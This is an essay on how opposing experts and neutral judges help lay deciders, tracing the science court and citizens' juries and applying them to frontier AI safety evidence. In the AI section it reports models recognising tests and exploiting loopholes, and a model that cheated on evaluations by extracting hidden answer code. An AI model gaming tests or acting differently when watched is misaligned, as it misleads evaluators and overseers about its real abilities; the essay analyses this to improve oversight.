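# Opposing Experts Before Lay Deciders: From the Science Court to Citizen Panels on Frontier AI

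## Expert advocacy, lay judgement and the safety evidence on frontier AI

A citizen panel is a group of randomly selected people who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and recommend what should be done. Suppose a government asked such a panel whether a company may release a new AI model. The panellists could not test the model, and few of them could judge anyone else's tests. They would hear mostly what the company had measured and chosen to publish. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed.

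One proposed remedy is to give the panel a second expert assigned to argue against the company, and another is to give it a neutral investigator. This choice is much older than AI, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from the courts.

### Two surveyors and a house

A couple want to buy a house with a long crack in the back wall. The seller's surveyor says the crack was caused by settlement that stopped decades ago, but the couple's own surveyor thinks the foundations are still moving. The couple must decide whether to buy, though they know nothing about foundations. They are lay deciders, people who must decide on a matter without expertise in it, as jurors, legislators and citizen panellists do.

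The couple could sit down with both surveyors and listen as each presents the photographs and measurements that support one reading of the crack, then questions the other. This is an adversarial procedure, in which the opposing sides choose and present the evidence and test each other's. Each surveyor acts as an advocate, a person who openly argues one side, and questioning the other side's witness is called cross-examination. If a simple question leads the seller's surveyor to admit to having watched the crack for six weeks in a dry summer, the couple learn something about the claim that the wall has stopped moving, even if they know no soil mechanics.

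Alternatively, the couple could hand the matter to a neutral engineer, who decides what to measure, digs a pit beside the wall, questions both surveyors and writes a report. Lawyers call this an inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral body gathers the evidence and asks the questions itself. The two procedures differ in who controls the evidence. At the kitchen table, the couple won't hear a fact that neither surveyor looked for or that neither wants to mention. The engineer might find it, but the couple then depend on one person's judgement of what to look for. Real procedures often mix the two. Judges in adversarial courts sometimes question witnesses, and the parties before an inquisitorial court can ask for further inquiries.

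An advocate can be sincere. A surveyor hired by the seller of a house may believe everything they say, but they have no duty to argue that the foundations are moving.

### Who judges the facts and who decides

Discussions of expert hearings often run together three arrangements that ask quite different things of the lay decider.

Experts may argue against each other before other experts, who settle the factual dispute and pass their findings on. The science court, a proposed hearing before neutral scientist judges, works this way. In the house example, a bench of structural engineers would hear both surveyors and report, say, that the wall is moving by two millimetres a year. The couple would then decide whether to buy, and at what price. They wouldn't have to choose between the surveyors, but they would have to trust the bench, and the question put to the engineers may leave out some of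 what the couple wanted to know.

Without the bench, the two surveyors argue directly before the couple, who must now decide both which surveyor is right about the wall and what to do about it. Jury trials with opposing expert witnesses work this way, as do some citizens' juries, in which a small panel of randomly selected people hears and questions witnesses, deliberates and reports.

In other citizens' juries, the organisers invite experts and the panellists question them, but no opposing advocate is assigned to challenge the testimony. The witnesses may still disagree, and a sharp panellist may notice a gap in what they say. But if the only experts who have examined the evidence work for an interested party, panellists may not know what to ask, even when they are free to ask anything.

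The names "science court" and "citizens' jury" are misleading. Scientists, not citizens, judge the facts in a science court, and a citizens' jury may not resemble a trial at all. These differences also limit how far evidence about one format applies to another. A study of how jurors cope with opposing experts has little bearing on how well a panel of scientists would do, and a well-run citizens' jury without advocates doesn't show what effect adding them would have.

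### What the developer of a frontier model publishes

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product such as a chatbot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. "General-purpose" means that the same model may write software, answer medical questions and plan a holiday, so nobody can give a panel a short list of uses to check. Because a model gets its abilities from training on data, not from instructions that a programmer wrote line by line, even its developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

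Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power. Many evaluations are scored sets of tasks. Others rely on expert opinion. OpenAI, for instance, has specialists question a model directly and record their judgements in surveys. Neither kind is a straightforward measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release.

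A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its evaluations, its safeguards and its own view of the risks. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, a typical example from September 2026, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that outside testing by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates frontier models, was consistent with this. Anthropic also raises its own rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

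A safety case goes a step further than a list of results. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It has four components:

- objectives, which say what "safe enough" means;
- arguments that the system meets them;
- evidence for the arguments;
- a scope, which says under what conditions all this holds.

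In their illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the system could not do such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results, expert consultation and a report from outside testers. The case expires once the model has improved beyond a stated margin.

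A system card reports test results, while a safety case uses such results to argue that a system will be safe for a set period under stated conditions. The system is assumed to be unsafe until that argument is convincing. Usually the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides, such as a board or a regulator. A citizen panel would come in at this last stage. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and hard to review. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

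### Four kinds of dependence on the developer

Developer-supplied evidence means safety tests, data and arguments that the company behind a product produced, selected or released. It raises four questions that a reformer would have to address separately: who runs the tests, who chooses what to report, who has access to check it, and who explains what it means. All four arise in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that argument claim by claim.

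Anthropic ran the central test itself. Most of its automated tests for this ability had become too easy for its models, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, who said whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Developers normally do such testing in-house. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, internal teams carry out the risk assessments, and outside assessors complement them where appropriate. Outsiders also run their own tests, but seldom without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies have given it access and free use of their models.

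A developer also has a separate power to choose what to report, which it can use without saying anything false. The Risk Report stated that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic had followed up with the five and explained that they had either been thinking of another threshold or lowered their assessment of the model on reflection. METR learned only through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

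A panel comparing several developers' cards would face the same problem on a larger scale. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that companies often test different things, and that even on a shared benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes a question about "file-drawer" risks, meaning evaluations that were run but not published. Developers can also restrict what outsiders publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, though it let the review appear without redactions. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

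Whether anyone can check a public claim depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Outside evaluators are often short of all three. Many can only send the model questions and read its replies, and two organisations had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some developers have promised evaluators much deeper access, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, find that most outside testing is still done through an external interface.

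Companies mostly grant this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Bak-Coleman (2026) goes further in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that an evaluator who hopes for another invitation, or for a job, has a reason to be lenient. This argument about incentives does not show that any particular evaluator gave way. METR, for example, used its access to the survey questions to criticise them. The crucial question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and METR thought this wording might nudge employees towards understating what the model could do.

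Evidence still has to be explained even when all of it is disclosed. The lowest answer that the survey allowed was "unlikely", which it defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen such answers would fit a risk of 40 per cent as well as they would fit one close to zero. METR agreed with Anthropic that the danger was very low, but it based this on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any such field. Its most important finding was that the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate to establish the conclusion, and a panellist told only that outside reviewers agreed would have missed this.

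Numbers can be just as misleading. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these measurements robust. Two advocates could each quote one of them accurately and give a panel opposite impressions, unless somebody asked how the cheating had been counted.

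A hearing could reduce only one kind of dependence on the company, the need to rely on it to interpret test results. An outside expert can explain to a panel what "below 50 per cent" leaves open, but even skilled questioning cannot produce the result of a test that nobody ran.

### Where the positions part

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that lay deciders need help with contested expert evidence, but they disagree about who should judge the facts. Supporters of expert judges think only scientists can tell a sound technical argument from a merely persuasive one. Supporters of hearings before citizens doubt that the facts can be fully separated from value judgements. Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on both the probability of harm and the level of risk a society should accept, and a hearing may not be able to settle one question without relying on an answer to the other.

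People also disagree about how opposition between experts affects listeners. An opponent may expose a weak survey or an omitted result. But opposition may also make a fringe view look like half of a balanced debate, or reward the better performer, so some critics would prefer to have a neutral body ask the questions. How well lay people judge between opposing experts is an empirical question, and so is whether an adversary uncovers evidence that one side would have withheld.

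The AI case is harder because the developer holds almost all the evidence. The couple with the cracked wall could solve that problem by walking away from the sale. It is unclear whether a developer would take part in a hearing designed to attack its claims and, if it did, what an opposing expert could learn beyond what the company had chosen to show.

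## The case for a science court: opposing experts before scientist judges

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a scientist at the Avco-Everett laboratories in the United States, proposed a new way for governments to get scientific advice. He described it in testimony to Congress and then in "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment", published in the journal *Science*. Experts who disagreed about the facts behind a public decision would argue their cases, and other scientists would judge those facts and publish the findings. Politicians, officials and voters would be involved only afterwards, in deciding what to do. A journalist coined the name "science court" nine years later, and Kantrowitz never liked it.

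### What was wrong with advisory committees

Kantrowitz was writing about what he called "mixed decisions", which combine science at its frontier with political or moral choices. One of his examples was the supersonic airliner. Whether such aircraft would harm the ozone layer is a question of fact, but how much harm to accept in return for faster flights is a political or moral choice. Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court*, a history of the proposal, that Kantrowitz had in mind cases where the government must act before scientists have reached a consensus.

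Advice usually came from a committee of experts. Kantrowitz objected that members often had preconceived ideas and that committees often lacked public accountability. Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose a committee on nuclear power includes an engineer who has spent twenty years designing reactors. The engineer may know more than anyone else in the room about how reactors fail, and may also badly want them built. If the committee reports that reactors are safe enough, an outsider can't tell how much of that conclusion came from the evidence and how much from the wish to build.

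Kantrowitz proposed three changes. The advisers should deal only with the scientific part of a mixed decision. The people who judge the facts should not also argue for a position, since someone who has to win an argument lacks the objectivity to weigh it. And the judges should publish their findings, so that others can reuse their reasoning and hold them to account.

None of this requires experts to give up their commitments. The engineer could still want reactors and would argue for them openly, as an advocate facing an opponent. Only the judges would have to be neutral, and finding a few neutral people is easier than getting a whole profession to be neutral.

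Kantrowitz meant the science court to limit scientists' power, though to some critics it sounded like rule by scientists. Cranor (1993), a philosopher who doubted that science courts would work, gives a fair account of the aims in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*. Kantrowitz wanted more accurate technical information and a way to expose discredited claims. He also wanted to curb scientists' influence over policy and stop politicians from presenting their political choices as scientific ones. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, borrows Pascal's definition of tyranny as the extension of authority beyond competence. A toxicologist can speak with authority about how many cancers a chemical will cause, but has only one vote, like everybody else, on how many are acceptable.

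The plan's central rule of conduct, according to Field, was that scientists who tell the public or officials about facts that bear on policy should be ready to answer questions in public, including questions from expert opponents. Scientists could follow that rule without a court, but a court would make the rule hard to avoid.

### Where the cross-examination came from

The 1967 article set off little debate. Cavicchi's bibliography, *The Science Court* (1993), lists no other work devoted to the subject before 1972, when Alvin Weinberg published "Science and Trans-Science". Weinberg separated the scientific part of a complex issue from its "trans-scientific" part, which Jurs takes to mean the moral and political side. He argued that scientists had to recognise that their specialised knowledge gave them no special authority on the trans-scientific part, and he suggested adversarial procedures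 for debating it. Kantrowitz later adopted such procedures for the scientific part instead.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University with degrees in physics and engineering, independently came up with almost the same plan as Kantrowitz. He had compared the public disputes over nuclear power and water fluoridation and found that the experts in both did not address each other's arguments. In the mid-1970s, one advertisement in the *New York Times* listed hundreds of scientists against nuclear power and another listed hundreds in favour, but readers could not tell from the lists which claims were true.

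In *The Science Court* (1993), a memoir of the affair, Mazur reprints the core of his 1973 proposal. Experts who disagreed would confront each other before a panel of scientifically competent judges, who need not be specialists in the field. The judges might rule on whether a given dose of radiation could cause a given number of cancers in a population, but not on whether society should accept those cancers in exchange for electricity. Mazur thought opponents' tendency to harden their positions might even help, because extreme positions are easier to compare. The judges could find that one side was wrong, that both were, or that the evidence left room for both views. In the last case, they would consider whether further research could narrow the disagreement. If it could not, policy makers would have to proceed knowing that the science was inconclusive.

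Mazur was corresponding about nuclear power with the physicist Hans Bethe, who suggested that he contact Kantrowitz. Mazur conceded that Kantrowitz had had the idea first. By Mazur's account, the two differed more in enthusiasm than in substance, since Kantrowitz was always surer that a science court would work.

In 1975 Kantrowitz restated the plan in *American Scientist*, under the title "Controlling Technology Democratically", and made two additions. Each side's advocate could now use cross-examination to expose weaknesses in the other's case, and the judges would come from a group of distinguished people who devoted themselves to scientific judgement. Jurs sees this as the point at which the proposal changed from a better kind of advisory panel into a permanent court.

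The science court was modeled on trials even though the legal scholar Harold Korn had published an influential critique of how judges handled technical evidence in 1966. One weakness Korn identified was that opposing parties presented the experts. Korn found in the system "an extreme tolerance for low-accuracy results". Martin (1979), a law professor at the University of Michigan, answers this objection in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, a speech to scientists. Martin argues that the worst faults of trials are not inherent in the method, but survive for social, political and historical reasons, and that the designers of a new institution could leave them out.

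Martin thought two features of a trial were worth keeping: its final answer and cross-examination. A trial ends with an answer that is final for that dispute. Scientists can wait indefinitely for the right answer, but policy makers can't. If they delay a decision about a food additive that may cause cancer, more people may fall ill, and the firms that make or use it may suffer more disruption. As for cross-examination, Martin complained of reading two learned discussions of the same issue that reached opposite conclusions and never answered each other. Experts who have to question each other in the same room, and in the same terms, can't ignore each other's arguments so easily.

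### How the task force's procedure would have worked

In early 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to study the idea. Kantrowitz chaired it, and Mazur recalls being the only member none of the others had heard of. The two drafted most of its interim report, which appeared in *Science* that August. The task force asked for an experiment rather than a permanent institution, and left many details to be worked out in test cases.

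The task force's procedure began with choosing an important policy question on which technical experts disagreed about the facts. Martin gives the example of saccharin, an artificial sweetener. A science court would consider whether saccharin causes cancer in humans and, if so, to what degree and under what circumstances, but not whether to ban it. The task force proposed that the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, pay for the first case.

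The court would next choose the advocates, whom the task force called case managers. It would invite interested groups to submit proposals for arguing each side and select among them by "processes similar to those used in selecting contractors for other purposes". In the saccharin case a manufacturer might apply to argue one side and a consumer group the other. The task force wanted advocates who were already parties to the dispute because they would have a reason to look hard for flaws in their opponents' case.

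Scientific agencies would jointly choose the judges, who had to be established experts in areas adjacent to the dispute. The task force ruled out anyone who did research on the disputed question and anyone with an evident bias. A panel on saccharin might include a statistician and a biochemist, but nobody who had published on sweeteners. Kantrowitz hoped this would keep preconceived opinions out of the judgement. The drawback is that the judges would know less about the subject than the advocates, so much would depend on how well each side explained its own evidence and attacked the other's.

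A referee would run the proceedings and enforce the rules. The judge does this in an ordinary trial, but the task force separated the role from judging and proposed that the referee be a scientist with a lawyer as adviser. It wanted the scientific community to keep full responsibility for the procedure.

Before any hearing, the two sides would exchange written statements of the factual claims on which their cases rested. Each side would accept or challenge the other's claims one by one, producing a list of agreed facts. A suitable claim would be "Rats that ate saccharin developed more tumours than rats that did not", because an opponent can check it against a study. "Saccharin is dangerous" would be unsuitable because it mixes a finding with a judgement about acceptable risk. Mazur considered this exchange the task force's most important addition to the earlier plans.

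The sides would then use mediation to try to narrow the claims still in dispute. Some disagreements are only about wording, and in Mazur's later small trials several disappeared once one side made a statement less extreme or more specific.

Whatever remained would go to a public hearing. Each advocate would present evidence but could not argue about policy. The task force insisted that each be able to cross-examine the other's positions "completely". Martin described oral or written questioning under informal rules and thought a good referee could stop advocates from badgering witnesses.

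After the hearing the judges would write a report with three parts. For saccharin, it might have looked like this:

- statements that neither side had challenged, such as the number of tumours in the rats that ate saccharin and in those that did not;
- statements that one side had challenged, each with the judges' finding, such as whether a survey of diabetics was large enough to detect a rise in cancer;
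- questions on which the evidence did not support any finding, such as the risk to a person who has one diet drink a day.

The judges could also suggest research to settle the open questions. Cranor expected the third part of such reports to be long, because opposing scientists in a heated dispute over a suspected carcinogen might agree on the tumour counts in test animals but on little else, least of all the danger to humans at low doses.

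The task force wrote that it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", but it hoped to provide a credible technical basis for urgent decisions. Kantrowitz (1977) added in *Science Court Experiment*, an article for trial lawyers, that a finding would hold only until new evidence arrived and that the court would make no recommendations. Congress or a regulator would then decide what to do about saccharin. Unlike a jury, these lay deciders would start from the scientists' findings on as much of the factual dispute as the evidence could settle.

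### Why the judges had to be scientists

Supporters of the plan argued on practical grounds that scientist judges would be more accurate and more efficient than lay judges. A judge who understands statistics can see that a small study which found no harm may have been too small to detect any, even if neither advocate says so. A lay judge depends on the opposing advocate to point this out and then has to decide whether the point is sound. Scientists would also not need a course in basic chemistry before each chemical case, and those who served for several years would become familiar with several fields.

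Kantrowitz also wanted the judges to weigh the science on each side, whatever the status or persuasiveness of the person presenting it. The argument for scientist judges is weaker here than it looks. Scientists may be harder to impress with a confident manner in their own subject, but the task force deliberately put them outside it, where they would have to rely partly on the advocates' explanations. They would still know how to read a table of results, but the task force had no trials to show how much that would help in an adjacent field, which was one reason it wanted an experiment.

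Martin saw that policy choices could also enter a technical finding through mathematical models. Scientists modeling a risk often have to assign values to quantities that nobody has measured, and a cautious value may make the risk look larger than an optimistic one would. Martin wanted any procedure to identify such assumptions for the policy maker and show how they affected the certainty of the answer. An opposing expert has a strong incentive to find them, but a scientist judge may regard the same assumptions as normal practice and let them pass, so this safeguard depends more on the advocates than on the judges.

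### Leesburg and the loss of White House support

The science journalist Daniel Greenberg used the phrase "science court" in February 1976, in an article that Mazur calls snide. The *New York Times* picked it up two weeks later, with a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes. The name brought publicity, but Mazur thought it also did damage from the start, because it suggested Galileo's time, when the authorities could dictate that the sun went round the earth.

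In September the task force presented its plan at a public meeting in Leesburg, Virginia. The National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department and the American Association for the Advancement of Science sponsored the meeting, which drew about 250 people, including scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the best-known critic there, ended up endorsing a trial of the procedure. Accounts of the rest of the audience's views differ. Kantrowitz reported a general endorsement with notable exceptions, and *BioScience* described the opponents as clearly in the minority, but a writer in *Nature* thought that "nothing was really decided".

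For a few months the plan nevertheless looked likely to go ahead. Both candidates in the 1976 presidential election, Ford and Jimmy Carter, endorsed the principle. On 2 January 1977 the *New York Times* reported that 28 leaders had endorsed a test. Jurs describes them as 28 organisations, including the American Chemical Society and the American Physical Society, but the newspaper's headline refers to "28 Leaders", and a society's president can support an experiment without committing the members. The National Science Foundation was preparing to accept bids to run the test.

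Carter took office less than three weeks later, and the plan for a federal test faded away. Mazur says the new White House was not hostile but had other priorities. *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, an article in Reason, says Carter's people declined to pursue it. Kantrowitz was more bitter. He thought politicians of both parties had paid lip service to the idea because they did not want an institution they could not easily control. His view has some merit, since a published finding would have limited what an official could say about the facts. But Ford lost the election before he could keep or break his promise, so the charge rests on the conduct of one administration, and new governments drop many of their predecessors' projects for more ordinary reasons.

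An attempt to hold a science court about a power line in Minnesota also failed, because the two sides never agreed on the procedure. By 1979 Kantrowitz himself was emphasizing the science court's procedure more than the creation of a new institution. Martin approved, because he thought a full science court was so grand that it suited only a few questions of great national importance, while existing agencies could adapt its methods to their own work and budgets.

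In the 1980s, lawyers adapted the idea of expert judges, proposing juries of college graduates, expert tribunals and a panel for cases about hazardous substances. Jurs proposed a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction to decide the most complex scientific lawsuits. Unlike the science court, it would settle the legal dispute as well as the facts.

### Mazur drops the judges

Looking back in 1993, Mazur still wanted the experiment but no longer wanted the judges. He and Kantrowitz had by then run several small trials at universities. In each trial, once the opposing experts had exchanged statements, they disagreed about much less than they or anybody else had expected. Nobody could settle the few claims still in dispute, usually because suitable data did not exist. Mazur concluded that there was no need to pay a panel of judges, who would have had to report repeatedly that current knowledge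 gave no answer.

In Mazur's revised version, a referee helps the two sides work out, in clear language, which relevant facts they agree on and which they do not, then gives both lists to policy makers, journalists and the public. Mazur described this as mediation and thought it should satisfy critics who feared an authoritarian court. In the 1970s the Washington lawyer Don Scroggin had proposed something similar, a "conflict-clarifying conference" that would have ended with a joint paper in which each side explained why it could not agree with the other. Scroggin wanted no official ruling because he held that a scientific fact is simply what scientists generally agree on.

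Mazur's case for the change rests on a few trials, held in universities and conducted as politely as a college seminar. He also assumed that judges would have recognised the missing data as readily as he did. Even if they had, their verdict might have been useful. When one expert says that the evidence proves harm and another says that it proves safety, a lay reader learns something from a neutral panel's finding that it proves neither, which a list recording only the disagreement would not provide.

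Field argued that the side that benefits from leaving things as they are has little reason to bargain unless it risks losing something, and a referee who can only mediate poses no such risk. Field therefore thought it might be critical for a third party to have the power to declare the facts inadequate. The same difficulty applies to safety evidence that one company controls. A list of open questions could show a citizen panel which tests were missing, but the company would have helped write the list and could refuse to agree that a gap mattered.

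Without judges, the lay deciders also receive the disputed facts unresolved. Mazur did not consider this a serious loss because he expected few of those facts to be resolvable. Eugene Garfield, founder of the newspaper *The Scientist*, had already questioned the need for judges for a different reason in a 1987 column, which he reprinted with *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (Garfield, 1989). He objected that the court's supporters assumed the public could not reach a balanced judgement after hearing both sides. He thought it could if scientists took the trouble to explain.

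## The case for opposing experts before citizens

If the public can reach a balanced judgement after hearing both sides, as Garfield thought, opposing experts could argue directly before citizens, without the panel of scientists. Supporters of this arrangement point to decisions like the one Oregon voters faced in 2010, when they had to decide whether people who repeatedly committed certain sex crimes should spend at least 25 years in prison. Criminologists can estimate whether such a sentence deters anyone, and officials can estimate its cost. But a voter who believes that justice requires long sentences may not care about deterrence, and one who worries about school budgets may care mostly about the cost. Expert judges might answer a narrow factual question correctly and still miss what many of those voters wanted to know, whereas citizens who hear the dispute themselves can ask about it.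 Citizens also have a strong claim to hear the evidence first-hand because they will pay for the prisons and live with the crime.

Supporters also argue that open advocates are safer than experts picked by an organiser for "balance". Roberts and Lightbody (2017), in *Experts and evidence in public decision making*, reviewed ten projects that gave citizens evidence on energy or the environment. One was a 2007 climate summit in London, attended by 152 members of the public. The organisers chose speakers from government, business, the trade unions, a consumer body and academia. Nobody put an opposing case, and the participants had been sent Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* beforehand. The organisers had some justification, because few climate scientists doubted that people were warming the planet. But that agreement did not settle how quickly Britain should cut its emissions or who should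 pay, and the participants could not easily tell which views the organisers had left out.

Listeners have reason to be careful with an advocate who declares a side, and an opponent has reason to tell them what that advocate omitted. Listeners are likely to be less careful with a speaker whom the organisers introduce as neutral, even if that speaker's choice of facts favours one side just as much. The argument depends on finding two capable advocates. If one side's advocate is poor, open advocacy may mislead a panel more than a careful lecture would.

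### Ned Crosby's citizens' jury

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in the early 1970s and founded the Jefferson Center in Minnesota to develop it. The Center draws a random pool of people and selects from it so that the jury resembles its community in age, education, race, place of residence and political affiliation. A jury usually has 15 to 24 members, though some have had only 12. The aim is to have enough members to represent the community's range of opinion, but few enough that the quieter ones still speak. A jury normally sits for three to six days because people new to a complicated policy need time to understand it.

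The jurors work on a charge, the question or set of questions they must answer by the end. Its wording can limit their answers. For example, a jury asked where a county should build its wind farms can't easily reply that the county should build none.

Crosby's design uses background experts, who explain the subject, and advocates, who argue for a position. For example, a background expert might describe how a city's pension fund works, and an advocate might then argue for closing it to new employees. The staff teach jurors to look for bias and ask tough questions, and every expert must leave ample time for questions and answer them briefly and directly. Jurors report each day on whether the staff seem fair, and they write the final recommendations in their own words. The Center's list of essential elements includes jurors questioning the experts, but not experts questioning each other.

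### Who questions the experts

Jurors' questions test a witness differently from an opponent's, although Roberts and Lightbody describe witnesses at citizens' juries as being "cross-examined by the jury". If an engineer tells a jury that a proposed wind farm will be quiet, a juror can ask how quiet, but an acoustics expert working for the other side would know to ask at what distance, in what wind and with how many turbines running.

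None of the ten project descriptions that Roberts and Lightbody compiled mentions advocates questioning each other's witnesses. Typically, a witness spoke for 10 to 20 minutes and then took questions from the citizens for 20 to 40. In some projects witnesses appeared separately, so a juror who noticed a contradiction between two of them could not ask both about it at once. At a 2016 jury in Adelaide on the nuclear industry, experts appeared in groups of four. Each gave a ten-minute talk, and then the group took questions for 45 minutes. In several projects, questioning witnesses as a group helped jurors work out why the experts disagreed.

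These descriptions are short and may omit informal exchanges. Even so, they suggest that formal cross-examination by an opponent is rare in citizens' juries.

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, the best-studied case, came closer to a confrontation. In 2010 and 2012 the campaigns could rebut each other, but not in a direct exchange. In 2014 advocates from both sides sat on the same panel and could challenge each other's claims immediately. Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, thought this probably helped the citizens weigh competing arguments. But an advocate who is replying can change the subject, whereas a cross-examiner can repeat a question until the witness answers or plainly refuses. Evidence from citizens' juries therefore mostly shows how people cope with opposing speeches and with asking their own questions. The evidence on cross-examination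 comes mainly from courts and mock juries.

### How the Oregon review works

An initiative is a law that citizens propose by petition and put directly to a public vote. It may be many pages long, and voters often learn about it from campaign advertisements. The Oregon review gives them a single page written by other voters who have spent several days on the measure. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues describe the review in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* as a form of Crosby's citizens' jury. After failing to get the review adopted in Washington state, Crosby worked with Tyrone Reitman and Elliot Shuford, who founded the non-profit Healthy Democracy Oregon. After a trial in 2008, the Oregon legislature authorised official panels for 2010 and made the review permanent in 2011.

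For each of the first panels, Healthy Democracy selected 24 registered voters at random, balanced by sex, age, ethnicity, education, residence, party and voting history. According to an explainer in the Oregon Legislature's records, panellists receive about the average daily wage in the state, and the organisers cover travel and childcare. Without these payments, the panel would lose many people who can't afford to miss work.

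The 2012 panels spent Monday learning about the process and the measure. On Tuesday the campaigns for and against presented their cases and rebutted each other. On Wednesday the panellists heard witnesses they had chosen from a list that Healthy Democracy drew up with the advocates. They could call an economist, for instance, if they doubted one campaign's figures. On Thursday the campaigns made their final presentations and the panellists started writing their statement. They finished it on Friday and held a press conference.

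The statement lists key findings and how many panellists agree with each, followed by arguments for and against the measure, written by the panellists on each side. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* explains that the law gives both campaigns equal time unless most of the panel decides otherwise, and lets the advocates comment on the draft arguments before the panel files them. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends voters before the election.

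The 2012 panel on Measure 85 established facts and made a political judgement, without needing a separate body for each task. When corporate tax receipts came in at least 2 per cent above forecast, Oregon returned the excess to companies as a refund called the "kicker". Measure 85 proposed to spend that money on schools instead. All 24 panellists found that the measure would not stop the legislature from moving existing school money elsewhere, so schools might end up with no more than before, but 19 of them still supported it.

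The panels were still limited by the information the campaigns provided. In 2010 supporters of longer prison sentences claimed, without giving evidence, that every dollar spent on imprisonment saved the state four dollars. The panel later saw a chart that put the saving at $1.03. Gastil and Knobloch report in *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* that the panellists could not verify the original claim and so could not use it. One panellist worried about getting "just small bits of info, instead of the whole amount". A witness list helps only if someone on it has the missing information.

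In 2014 Healthy Democracy cut the review to four days and the panels to about 20 people, and dropped most of the neutral background witnesses. In earlier years these witnesses had confirmed or debunked the advocates' claims, and had sometimes told the panel that nobody could predict a measure's effects with any precision. The share of panellists who felt they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision fell from 90 per cent in 2010 to 79 per cent in 2012 and 71 per cent in 2014. Gastil and colleagues suspect that losing the neutral witnesses contributed to the 2014 decline. But it can't explain the 2012 decline, and the subjects in 2014, which included genetically modified food and pension reform, were also harder.

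### What the evaluations found

John Gastil worked on all the main evaluations and was not a detached observer, because he had proposed adapting citizens' juries to initiatives in a book published in 2000. But public research grants paid for much of the work, and the reports describe the organisers' mistakes in some detail.

Gastil and colleagues checked every assertion in nine statements from 2010 to 2014 against the text of the measure, the evidence the panel heard and other public information. On average, 98 per cent of the sentences contained no factual or legal error. Five of the nine statements had no accuracy problems. The worst, on labelling genetically modified food in Oregon, scored 91.3 per cent. It wrongly said that the measure would require labels on food that was not genetically modified, and it presented a policy recommendation about salmon as a finding.

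A more revealing error came from the 2012 panel on private casinos, which stated that 25 cents of every dollar of casino revenue would go to the state lottery. Under the measure, casinos would pay 25 per cent of their revenue to the state, which would put 80 per cent of that into the lottery fund, so the correct figure was 20 cents. All 24 panellists endorsed the wrong figure, and the first evaluation of that year's statements missed the mistake and reported no obvious factual errors. An error like this can survive if neither campaign has any reason to correct it. The accuracy scores are also limited because a statement can be entirely true and still omit an important fact that nobody told the panel.

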